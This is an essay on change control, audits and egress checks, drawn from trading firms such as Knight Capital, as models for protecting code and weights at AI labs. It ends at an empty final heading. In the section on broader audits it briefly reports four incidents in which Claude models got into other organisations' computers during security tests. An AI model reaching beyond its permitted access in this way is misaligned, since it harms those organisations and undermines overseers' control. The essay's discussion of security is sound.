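# Change control in trading firms as a model for securing code and weights at AI labs

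## Why AI labs are compared with trading firms

Change control is the set of rules for who may change a system, who must approve the change and what record the organisation keeps of it. Banks depend on it, as do quantitative trading firms, which use statistics and computer programs to decide what to buy and sell. These programs can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a problem, and much of what makes them profitable is knowledge that a rival could use. Frontier AI labs, which build the most capable AI models, have similar worries because they run live services and hold code and files that competitors and foreign governments want. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the labs should learn from the trading firms. He made the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph he published online himself (Fortune 2025).

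AI labs and trading firms both employ researchers who want to run new code many times a day. In *Research at Scale*, Rob Hahn, who heads the research platform at the trading firm Optiver, puts shortening the loop from idea to validated result ahead of every other goal. If preparing one trading day's data for one financial instrument takes an hour of computing, he calculates, preparing a thousand days in sequence takes about six weeks, and doing so for a hundred instruments takes roughly eleven years. Optiver therefore splits the work into more than 100,000 jobs and runs them in parallel. Research would stop if a manager had to approve each job, but if nothing needed approval, any one researcher could change what the firm trades or take its trading code.

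The usual approach is to leave research fairly free and put the controls around production, the live systems that trade real money or serve real users. A program that quotes prices on an exchange is in production, while a copy that replays last year's prices on a researcher's machine is not. A typical change control rule requires a named colleague to approve any edit to the order-sending code, and requires the firm to log who wrote the edit, who approved it and when it went live. Separation of duties means that no single person can both make a change and approve or release it. For example, one person might write a new pricing formula, a second approve it and a third load it onto the trading machines. Two other people then have a chance to catch a mistake, and a saboteur would need help from a colleague.

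Trading firms most fear losing alpha, the part of a strategy's expected return that comes from knowing something competitors do not. *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of Jane Street's podcast *Signals and Threads*, includes a hypothetical example from In Young Cho, who helps lead machine-learning research at the trading firm. A pension fund's trades usually have little effect on prices, except in one unusual holding, where every trade moves the market a lot. Cho's aim in the example was to offer the fund a better price, but whoever spotted the pattern first would have alpha and could pass it on in a sentence.

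An AI lab's algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building a model, are an asset of that kind. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for how much data to use with a model of a given size, are a published example. Model weights are a different sort of asset. They are a model's learned parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Nobody could recite the weights of GPT-4 to a competitor, but a thief who copied the file would have the model without paying to train it.

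### From an idea to a live system

Cho divided trading research into roughly four stages. Researchers first explore, using tools that let them test and discard hypotheses quickly. Next they collect data, such as the dates, times and sizes of past trades and the price moves around them, and correct errors caused by stock splits and ticker changes. Then they fit a model that predicts something useful, perhaps a linear regression or a deep neural network. Finally, they turn the predictions into orders that the firm can reliably execute, which Cho called productionization. In her view, only half the work is done when this last stage begins.

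Part of the trouble is that the code that produced a good research result may not be the code that trades. Ron Minsky, who hosts the podcast and co-heads technology at Jane Street, pointed out that the research may sit in a spreadsheet or a Python notebook, while the trading system is a separate program that does the mathematics in its own way and is written in OCaml, the language Jane Street uses in-house. Optiver's engineers describe the same problem in *Designing for latency and research iteration*, and want simulation to stay true to production so that research does not succeed in ways the live system cannot reproduce. Jane Street sometimes avoids the gap by doing research inside a simulated copy of the production system, but Cho said a researcher must then learn a whole library of code to make even a very small change, such as adding a couple of parameters to the hundreds already there.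 She thought quick and dirty tools were the better choice in a new market, where most ideas will fail, but admitted that they had hurt the firm's live trading in many ways.

Before a strategy goes live, someone other than its inventor should review the evidence and the code. One familiar problem to look for is survivorship bias, which Cho mentioned. If a researcher tests a strategy over fifteen years using only the stocks that exist today, the test leaves out the companies that failed and the result looks better than it should. Another is a result that nobody can repeat. Minsky complained that a Python notebook lets its user run the pieces in any order, so the page can show a result that the same code would not give if run from top to bottom. A firm cannot review every edit this closely, so it writes down what counts as a material change, and British regulators have examined how firms define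 this.

After review, the firm trades the strategy with a small amount of money. Historical data cannot show how other traders will react to the firm's own orders, so the firm sends small orders, compares the prices it gets with the prices the model expected, and limits what it can lose in the meantime. If the results hold up, it raises the limits until the strategy runs at full size. According to Hahn, today's experiments turn into risk checks and position limits as well as models and signals, so a firm that controls changes to trading code but not to limits leaves a gap in its change control.

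An AI experiment follows a roughly similar path. A researcher tries an idea, such as a new way for the model to learn from its own attempts at a problem, on a small model for hours or days. Most ideas go no further. The lab combines the rest in a large training run, in which a cluster of chips adjusts the weights over weeks or months and saves copies of them to storage along the way. Staff then train the model further to make it useful and well behaved, and test what it can do, including how people could misuse it. To release the model, the lab copies the weights to the servers that answer users, often for a limited group first. This limited release serves much the same purpose as a trading firm's small live trades.

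The weights file exists and is worth stealing long before the model reaches production, so a lab that guarded only its live service would start protecting the weights too late. The exposure does not shrink after release. Aschenbrenner expected the fleets of machines running finished models to be much larger than the training clusters, and worried that labs would protect them much less.

### Aschenbrenner's comparison

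Aschenbrenner thought security at AI labs was little better than at a random startup. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and staff gossiped at parties in San Francisco. He argued that labs could protect their secrets even though know-how travels in people's heads, and he cited quantitative trading firms as evidence. People had told him that in an hour of conversation they could give a competitor enough to bring their firm's alpha to about zero, yet these firms keep their secrets and their edge. In his view, many of the key algorithmic secrets in AI would also fit in a short conversation. He thought that merely adopting the best practices of secretive hedge funds, or the care that Google takes with customer data, would put the labs in a much better position against ordinary economic espionage.

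He also thought that probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more need the basic idea, and that a lab can vet, wall off and closely monitor a group that small.

His evidence about trading firms is thin. He cited "a number of people" without naming them or their firms. Talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he again relied on friends in quantitative trading. He added that alpha often persists for many years and even decades, and inferred that the ruinous phone call to a competitor does not seem to happen. The firms do try to keep their secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's Secrets Spill Into Open and Face Rivals' Scrutiny* (2025), a poster with the wartime slogan "Loose Lips Sink Ships" long hung in Jane Street's offices. It is harder to say whether they succeed. In its 2024 lawsuit against the hedge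 fund Millennium, Jane Street alleged that its secrets had got out.

Steady profits do not prove that a trading firm keeps its secrets, since it can earn well for twenty years by finding new alpha as fast as the old decays. *Jane Street Wants Its Secrets Back*, a finance column about Jane Street's lawsuit, explains that when employees leave, hedge funds often rely on non-compete agreements and garden leave, a paid period after resignation during which the employee may not work for a competitor. By the time it ends, the strategies the person knew have gone stale, so such secrets have to last only months or a few years. Some of a firm's edge also depends on equipment, which a rival who learned the strategy would still have to build. *Trading toward AGI*, a 2026 Blockworks newsletter by Byron Gilliam, describes how traders went from competing on pattern-spotting to competing on speed, with long-distance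 microwave links and machines placed close to the exchanges, and quotes Minsky as saying that some of Jane Street's strategies must respond in under 100 nanoseconds.

Aschenbrenner proposed hedge-fund practice as a remedy for the espionage labs faced at the time, and did not claim it would stop a determined state. He expected China to try much harder once its leaders understood what AI could do, and wrote that the labs would then need government help. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority. The measures he listed for this stage include data centres with no connection to outside networks, security clearances for research staff, and sign-off by several people before any code runs, and he did not describe any trading firm that works this way.

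Aschenbrenner conceded that a lab that accepted a 10% slowdown might lose ground to other labs, but argued that a country whose labs all accepted it would keep a lead that theft would otherwise wipe out. This fits poorly with the trading example, because a trading firm guards its alpha to avoid a loss that it would bear itself, whereas on his argument much of the harm from a leak at an AI lab falls on the country. Trading firms may show that a private company can keep portable secrets, but an AI lab doesn't have the same incentive to do so.

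Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described AI secrets in much the same terms. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, he said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are "a few lines of code", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the US government to step in, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but he was also in a position to know how long the code is.

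*How useful is the information you get*, a forum post about working inside AI companies, doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce". It argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not that far behind the closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. If that is right, a lab's know-how is worth a good deal less than a trading firm's alpha, and hedge-fund secrecy would protect little apart from the weights. Aschenbrenner thought open models were good because the labs had until recently published nearly everything, and he expected the gap to widen once they stopped.

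Patel also objected that several groups often invent the same thing at about the same time, so keeping a secret gains little. Aschenbrenner replied that even six months or a year would make a huge difference. He cited a wartime example in which Enrico Fermi withheld his measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor, and German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, settled on heavy water. The example shows that withholding a single number can matter a great deal, but not how often it does.

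In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the labs need to be locked down but preferred a different model. He wanted steadily increasing security of the kind governments apply to comparably powerful military secrets. He did not want to leave the decision to the labs because he saw no sign that they would do what was necessary. He added that common rules would keep the playing field level. They would also deal with the 10% problem, which a lab would still face if it copied a hedge fund on its own initiative.

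### Trading firms that train large models

Some trading firms have come to resemble AI labs. On April 15, 2026, CoreWeave (2026), which rents out computing power for AI, announced that Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to use its cloud and had bought $1 billion of its shares. Jane Street said in the announcement that its research involves "training large, complex models on massive volumes of noisy data". A CoreWeave executive said the firm "operates like a frontier lab". CoreWeave has an interest in praising its customer, but the size of the order gives the comparison some support.

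Jane Street rents that computing power, but Gilliam reported that it also owns a data centre in Texas and plans another, and that its competitor Hudson River Trading trains its models in one built inside a Norwegian mountain. According to Gilliam, the firms build their own models to predict prices because general-purpose models from OpenAI or Anthropic do not suit the task. The firms also have to balance accuracy against speed, since a large model may forecast the next minute well but take too long to do so.

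A trading firm that uses trained models now has some of its alpha in a weights file. Much as with a lab's model, a thief could take the file without understanding it, and nobody could convey its contents in an hour's conversation. The firm also needs change control over who may replace the file that the live system reads.

Controlling who can change a system is different from controlling who can take its contents. An engineer with read-only access to the trading code cannot break the live system but can copy every line. A researcher whose edit goes live without review can lose the firm a great deal of money without stealing anything. Aschenbrenner's comparison with hedge funds is about theft. The clearest measure in his monograph for controlling changes, sign-off by several people before code runs, is one of his defences against states. Two-party authorization, which requires a second person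 to approve a sensitive action, can apply to both software releases and downloads of the weights. Egress control, which limits what data, or how much of it, can leave a network, does not stop a bad change.

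## Sarbanes-Oxley: what auditors check when software changes

Many programmers first meet change control through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The US Congress passed it in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, to make company accounts more trustworthy. Under section 302, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that each quarterly and annual report contains no material untruth as far as they know, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in those controls. Section 404(a) requires management to assess its internal control over financial reporting once a year, meaning the checks meant to keep the accounts reliable. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine the same controls and give its own opinion.

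The Act itself doesn't require change tickets, second approvals or a barrier between developers and production, though people in the software industry often talk as if it did. None of these sections mentions software. Auditors demand these practices because they have to judge the controls and can't do so without looking at the programs.

Software now does much of the checking behind a large company's accounts. A program might block an invoice unless the customer has a contract and the price matches the price list. An auditor who tests the program on a few cases can rely on it for a million invoices because it applies the same rules every time, which a clerk might not. But this only works while the program stays the same. If a developer can change it unnoticed after the test, the test shows very little about later invoices. The auditor therefore has to find out who can change the program and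 how the company would know. The automated checks depend on company-wide controls over program changes, program development, access and computer operations, which auditors call IT general controls.

### How an auditor decides what to test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise auditors, sets the rules for the section 404(b) audit. Under its standard *AS 2201*, auditors work from the top down. They start with the financial statements and ask what could go wrong in each significant account. In revenue, for instance, the company might record sales that never took place or bill customers at the wrong price. The auditors look next at company-wide controls, such as the audit committee's oversight, and then at individual processes. They often follow a single transaction from its origin to the ledger, using the same documents and systems as the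 company's staff. This leads them to the controls worth testing, and where several controls address the same risk, they needn't test them all.

Auditors look for material weaknesses, which are deficiencies that, alone or together, leave a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent a material misstatement in its accounts or catch it in time. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large enough to matter to an investor. A material weakness can exist even if no misstatement has occurred, and auditors may not conclude that a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts.

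Under paragraph .11, auditors need not test a control if its failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. An auditor would therefore have no duty to check whether a company had left its most valuable secret on an open network drive, as long as the accounts were still correct.

Appendix B allows a shortcut called benchmarking. A fully automated control generally doesn't break down through human error, so the auditor can test it thoroughly once, treat the result as a baseline, and in later years check only that nobody has changed it. The auditor can do this only if the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and must keep testing them. A report showing when the company compiled the programs now in production is useful evidence. If the report is reliable and shows that a billing program was compiled before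 the baseline test, nobody has replaced the program since. The auditor still has to set a new baseline from time to time, and sooner if an error would have serious consequences.

Benchmarking suits stable programs and can work especially well for purchased software that the customer cannot modify. It would do little for a company that releases new billing code every day.

The appendix also warns that an automated control may depend on files, tables and parameters outside the program. Its example is a calculation of interest income that relies on a table of rates. Someone who edits the table changes the result while the program and its compilation date stay the same. The SEC's Advisers Act case against the hedge fund Two Sigma concerned a similar gap, since the firm's approval process did not cover its model parameters between 2019 and 2023.

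### A worked example

Suppose a company charges by usage and bills $4 billion a year. Its billing program multiplies each customer's usage by a price and puts the total on an invoice. The auditor asks for a list of the year's changes to the program and receives 640 entries. AS 2201 sets no sample size but calls for more evidence where the risk is higher. The auditor picks 40 at random.

For each of the forty changes, the auditor looks for a dated request, a record that somebody tested the change, and an approval by someone other than the author. The auditor also checks that the change was released by a colleague of the author, or by an automated tool under rules the author can't alter. Asking the engineers whether they follow this routine isn't enough, so the auditor reads the records and checks that each approval came before the release. The auditor might also have someone try to release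 an unapproved change in a test copy of the system, to see whether the tool blocks it.

Thirty-nine of the changes pass. The fortieth altered how the program rounds partly used units, and one engineer wrote it, approved it from a second account and released it late at night. A control can count as effective without working perfectly every time, so the auditor doesn't fail the company immediately. The exception may be less serious if billing had stopped, the engineer followed a written emergency procedure, and a colleague reviewed the fix the next morning. If instead the engineer had the rights to approve her own work, any of the 600 changes outside the sample could have gone live in the same way. The auditor would then normally test more of them and find out who else has those rights.

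Next the auditor works out how much harm the gap could have done, whether or not any invoice was wrong. Suppose an error of $40 million would be material. A 1% error in the billing program would reach that in a year, so the gap looks serious unless another control would have caught the error. The finance department would notice an error of that size, about $3.3 million a month, if it recalculates each month's bills from the raw usage logs and investigates any difference above $1 million. If it only checks that revenue is close to last month's, it would probably miss the error, and the auditor has probably found a material weakness.

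If a company has a material weakness at the end of its financial year, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on its internal control, which investors can read, even if every figure in the accounts is correct. The auditor reports lesser problems that still deserve attention, called significant deficiencies, to the audit committee in writing, and gives management a written list of the rest. Because the opinion describes the controls as they stood at year end, the company can avoid an adverse one by fixing the problem in time. If it withdraws the engineer's rights in April and the new arrangement runs long enough for the auditor to test it, the March exception need not affect the opinion. This is reasonable for accounts, because the company can correct a billing error before it publishes, but it would be a poor rule for secrets, because someone who copied a file in March still has it in December.

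All of this assumes that the list of 640 entries is complete. If it comes from the ticket system, it leaves out any change made without a ticket, and forty perfect samples would be evidence only about the changes that had one. The auditor therefore also starts from a record that developers can't edit, such as the release tool's log or the compilation dates, and looks for a ticket for each new version. A version with no ticket is usually more serious than a ticket with a missing approval, because the company may not know that the change happened. The PCAOB's separate standard on audit evidence has auditors test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company supplies, or the controls over it.

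Sampling also detects repeated violations much more reliably than single ones. If developers skipped approval for 32 of the 640 changes, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If they skipped it for six, the chance falls to about a third. A saboteur's single unapproved change would have a one in sixteen chance of being sampled. In accounting, a later check such as the finance department's recalculation may still catch the resulting error. But a company that wants to stop a single disastrous change or theft needs a control that applies to every attempt.

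Failures of this kind are common. According to KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024), a study by the data firm Ideagen Audit Analytics of filings from 2004 to 2022 found that IT problems had become, for the first time, the issue auditors cited most in adverse opinions. KPMG says material weaknesses in change management often arise because the same people can both develop software and put it into production. It thinks newer release tools, and developers' greater freedom to use them, have made such deficiencies more common. KPMG, an audit firm that also earns money from advising on these controls, gives no figures for that last point. Still, one would expect more such deficiencies at a company where developers release their own work many times a day, as many at AI labs and trading firms would like to.

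### Whom the law binds

Sections 302 and 404 apply to companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, usually because they have sold securities to the public. Most quantitative trading firms are private partnerships or similar, so these sections don't apply to them. A few, such as Virtu Financial, are listed, as are most of the big banks. Congress has exempted smaller listed companies from the auditor's opinion required by section 404(b), and many newly listed companies are exempt from it for up to five years.

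So most of the companies whose secrecy Aschenbrenner admired do not have auditors examining their change control each year. The examination also doesn't guarantee much about trading. Knight Capital was a listed company when a deployment that nobody checked nearly destroyed it in 2012, and the SEC's case against it rested on the market access rule for brokers, not on Sarbanes-Oxley.

### AI labs as listed companies

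Several AI developers already fall under the Act. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been through these audits for many years. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) filed for a Nasdaq listing on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it.

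The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company as a "non-accelerated filer", a category exempt from section 404(b). Companies that have just begun to file reports normally have this status, but Anthropic is too large to keep it. It did not claim emerging growth company status, which brings the longer grace period. SEC rules let any newly public company leave both management's assessment and the auditor's opinion out of its first annual report. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December and the SEC keeps its current rules, both will first appear in the report due in early 2028 and will describe the controls as of December 31, 2027. The officers' certificates under section 302 start sooner, with the first regular report.

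That gives Anthropic a little over thirteen months from its first day of trading. KPMG estimates that a company's first round of compliance often takes more than a year, and longer if it has invested too little in IT. In 2021 and 2022, first-time filers accounted for their largest share of adverse assessments since the Act's early years. KPMG thinks a likely reason is that some companies rushed to list.

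OpenAI had not listed by the start of December 2026. In June it announced that it had submitted a confidential filing and that a listing might take a while, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, thought it would be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (Reuters, in The Standard, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the expected date in the first half of that year. If OpenAI lists then and follows the same timetable as Anthropic, its first internal-control audit would assess the controls in place at the end of 2028.

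### What the audit would reach at a lab

An auditor who starts from a lab's accounts will reach the systems that measure, price and bill customers' usage, and those that record what the lab owes for computing power. Some of the code that serves the model would also come into scope, because labs charge by the token, a short fragment of text, and need software to count tokens. If an outside company runs part of the billing, the auditor also needs evidence about that company's controls, often a report from that company's auditor.

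By the logic of paragraph .11, research code and model weights would mostly fall outside the audit, because a researcher could hide a harmful behaviour in a training run, or take the weights home, without making any figure in the accounts wrong.

Sarbanes-Oxley could arguably cover the theft of weights. The official definition of internal control over financial reporting includes policies for preventing, or promptly detecting, the unauthorised acquisition or use of company assets, if this could have a material effect on the financial statements. Weights are an asset in the everyday sense, and a thief who copies them has acquired them without authorisation. But American accounting rules generally require companies to record research spending as a cost when they incur it, so a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train may be worth almost nothing on the balance sheet. The lab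 also still has its weights after the theft. If it later lost customers because of the theft, revenue would fall and accurate accounts would show the fall. The argument might persuade a cautious auditor to ask some questions about the weights, but I don't expect it to bring them into the yearly tests.

Weights could also come into scope if a lab uses its own model to read customer contracts and work out how much revenue to record. The model would then be part of the accounting system, and its weights would play the role of the rate table in the Appendix B example. The auditor would want to know who can replace one version of the model with another. But the auditor could be satisfied with the answer even if hundreds of employees were able to copy the weights.

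It also becomes harder for auditors to test whether someone other than the author approved a change. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) that Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. If an engineer asks Claude to change the billing program and then approves the change, the log may show two names although only one person was involved. If a second copy of Claude approves it, both copies may miss the same mistakes. AS 2201 requires auditors to ask whether the person who performs a control has the authority and competence to do so, which assumes that a person performs it.

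A listing may still improve security indirectly. Labs may use one login system for billing and research, and KPMG notes that weak control of administrator accounts can undermine many other controls, because such accounts can bypass them. A lab that has to remove departing employees' access promptly for its auditor might as well do it everywhere. But a company can also keep its audit cheap by moving its finance systems onto a separate network and leaving its other systems unchanged.

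Anthropic also warned investors that state-backed hackers or insiders might gain access to its models, and that someone might take a job there under a false identity to do so, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The internal-control audit doesn't cover these warnings because they aren't part of the financial statements. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 is more relevant to the weights, since it requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. But it applies only after a theft, and only if the company has noticed it.

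### Audits that could cover more

Zhang proposes extending the method to AI labs. Securities law would require continuous oversight of a lab's critical safety controls and regular assessments by independent auditors, and regulators would look into any material weakness. She points to four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers during outside security tests, and attributes them to miscommunication and badly configured test environments. Securities regulation tries to prevent organisational failures of this sort.

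She also expects shareholders to hold managers accountable, which is harder at Anthropic than at most companies. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can sell or sue, but they can't expect to outvote the founders. Anthropic chose this structure to protect its mission from investor pressure, which could as easily push a lab to spend less on safety as more. Its board has a two-member safety and risk committee.

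Independence is another difficulty. Zhang reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion to expand capacity for independent AI assessment. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow PCAOB independence rules, and nobody has settled comparable rules for assessors of AI labs.

Two newer arrangements also involve outside audits. President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, which the Associated Press reported covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would break its promise but not the law. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Like the billing sample, annual audits would have trouble catching one-off events unless the auditor also checks the controls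 that act on every attempt.

The value of either arrangement for securing code and weights will depend on what the auditor has to give an opinion about. A financial auditor can call a weakness material because there is an agreed definition of a misstatement and a sum of money to compare it with. For weights, a material weakness might be one that leaves a reasonable possibility that someone could copy the complete file, or replace the version in production, without the lab finding out in time. An auditor could test for that and report a failure before any theft. A similar definition for safety as a whole would be much harder to write, because experts still disagree about what a failure would look like.

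## Knight Capital, 2012: a deployment that nobody checked

Knight Capital Americas, a stockbroker in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012, including its own trades and its customers'. On the morning of August 1, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because one of its servers was still running old code. The most detailed account is the SEC's order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but the *Form 10-K* for 2012 from its parent company, Knight Capital Group, also traces the loss to the installation of trading software.

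### The code left on the servers

The software at fault was SMARS, a program that routed orders to the exchanges. It split a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares, the "parent" order, into smaller "child" orders according to how many shares each market had available. An old SMARS feature called Power Peg used a counter to track the shares bought or sold and stop the child orders once the customer's order was complete.

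Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on production servers, where it could still run. In 2005 its engineers wanted the counter for another purpose and moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code. They didn't test Power Peg again, so nobody discovered that, once switched on, it would now keep trading for the same customer indefinitely.

Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was preparing to open a new programme for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code to let its customers take part and to replace Power Peg. The programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A "yes" now sent the order to the exchange's programme on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code. Knight was therefore safe only if every server had the new code before the first flagged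 order arrived.

Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for releasing code, but there were none for the router.

The seven servers that received the new code handled their orders correctly, but the eighth never received it, so reviewing the code more carefully wouldn't have helped. An auditor sampling change tickets could easily miss this kind of error, because the ticket for the release might have every approval it needed. Somebody had to compare what was running on each server with what the firm had approved. With eight servers that takes a few minutes, and the SEC thought that "a simple double-check" could have averted the event.

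### Forty-five minutes

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., orders for the new programme that were meant for pre-market trading caused an internal system to e-mail a group of staff. Over the next hour and a half it sent 97 messages that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the fault.

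Trading began at 9:30. The eighth server received flagged orders, started Power Peg and sent child orders without pause. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its trading also moved prices, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

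Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the open but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The trades were accumulating in an account where Knight temporarily held several kinds of positions, including any that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had given its technology team no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

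One attempted fix made matters worse. During live trading, Knight's team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Rolling back a bad release is normal and usually sensible, but here the old version contained the broken Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers began to do what the eighth was doing. A rollback is safe only if everything that feeds the program is rolled back too.

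The loss was larger than the $321 million in cash and similar assets that the parent company held for emergencies at the end of the year. In the quarter of the loss, the company raised about $360 million after costs by selling convertible preferred stock, which investors can exchange for ordinary shares. The number of its ordinary shares outstanding roughly doubled over the year. In December it agreed to merge with GETCO, another trading firm.

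### The missing review and the missing exit check

Knight lacked two controls. A review of the deployment would have prevented this particular fault, and a check on orders immediately before they went to the market would have cut the loss to a small fraction of its size even with the fault in place.

Suppose a customer wants 500 shares, and the router buys 300 on one exchange and 200 on another. An exit check adds the shares already bought to those in open orders and compares the total with the customer's 500. If Power Peg then tries to buy another 100, the total would be 600, so the check blocks the order. The check must leave out cancelled orders, because routers often withdraw an order from one exchange and try another. Another part of Knight's order system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but Knight had built no link to send that information to SMARS.

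The firm had controls against erroneous orders, but nearly all of them checked orders before they reached the router, so they could not catch orders that the router created. SMARS had a price cap that stopped it from trading more than 9.5% away from the best price on offer. The cap didn't limit quantity or cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 orders had.

The exit check also needs a limit on the firm's total exposure, in case the comparison fails or the customers' orders are wrong. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Staff were supposed to notice the breach on a monitoring screen called PMON. PMON gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

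Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second. At that pace, an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within about a second. SMARS would have reached even a very loose firm-wide limit of $500 million in under four minutes, and the loss would have been about $35 million if it had grown in proportion. These figures are rough because the real pace was probably uneven, but they show that the limit didn't have to be precise.

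An exit check would also have contained the damage from the rollback, which no review of the July deployment could have foreseen. Firms still need review, because without it they will keep having bad releases and will have to halt trading to sort them out. But if a firm could have only one, Knight's experience favours the exit check.

The exit check works only if it is independent of the code it checks. Power Peg's counter also limited orders, but it was part of the router, and an engineer working on something else unknowingly disabled it in 2005. The exit check should be a separate program that the people who release new versions of the router can't change on their own.

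AI labs also have exits, such as the network connections out of the machines that store model weights. Egress controls there would act on an attempt to copy the weights whether the thief had stolen a password or was a trusted engineer. Knight could have compared what its router sent out with what it took in, since the first should not exceed the second. A lab couldn't make the same comparison because a model's legitimate output has no fixed total. A cap on the amount of data leaving is closer to the capital limit that Knight lacked.

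### The market access rule

When Knight failed, American brokers were already legally required to have such a check. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains the rule with examples, including a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million. During its failure less than two years later, Knight averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second.

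The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they reach it. The checks must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they appear to duplicate earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It may let only authorised people use the systems that reach the market.

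Some firms asked the SEC to let them count only completed trades towards the limits. The SEC refused, because a fast program can enter far more orders than a firm can afford before any are completed. It did let brokers discount open orders if a sound model showed that many would never be filled. A broker can also split a customer's limit across exchanges. If a customer may risk $1 million and trades on five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 at each, but it can't raise the limit at one because the customer has used less at another.

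The rule concentrates on the exit because every order has to pass through it, whatever produced the order. Some orders come from code the broker has never seen. Before the rule, some brokers let hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, a practice called naked access. Direct access appealed to these customers partly because it helped keep their strategies confidential. Requiring brokers to review every line of trading code would have been unworkable for these customers and would have slowed the brokers' own research. A check at the exit doesn't slow research, and it still limits the losses from a bad experiment.

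The SEC's market access rule also covers software releases to some extent, because it requires brokers to manage the "other risks" of market access. The SEC relied on this wording when it faulted Knight for having no procedures for releasing code to SMARS, the program that sent its orders to the market, or for retesting old code. The findings did not extend to Knight's research.

The rule also requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive to certify that they comply. Neither requirement helped much at Knight. The SEC found that the compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 one trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether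 others could send bad orders too. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but correct wording would hardly have helped, because he believed that the controls complied.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about a fortieth of what it had lost, in the first case that the SEC brought under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software and limited its orders. In the SEC's announcement (2013), Daniel Hawke, who ran its market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask of every component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The rule is still in force. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that supervises brokers, mentions controls that promptly reverse temporary changes to a customer's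 credit limit, because a limit that somebody raised and forgot gives little protection.

### What the auditors concluded

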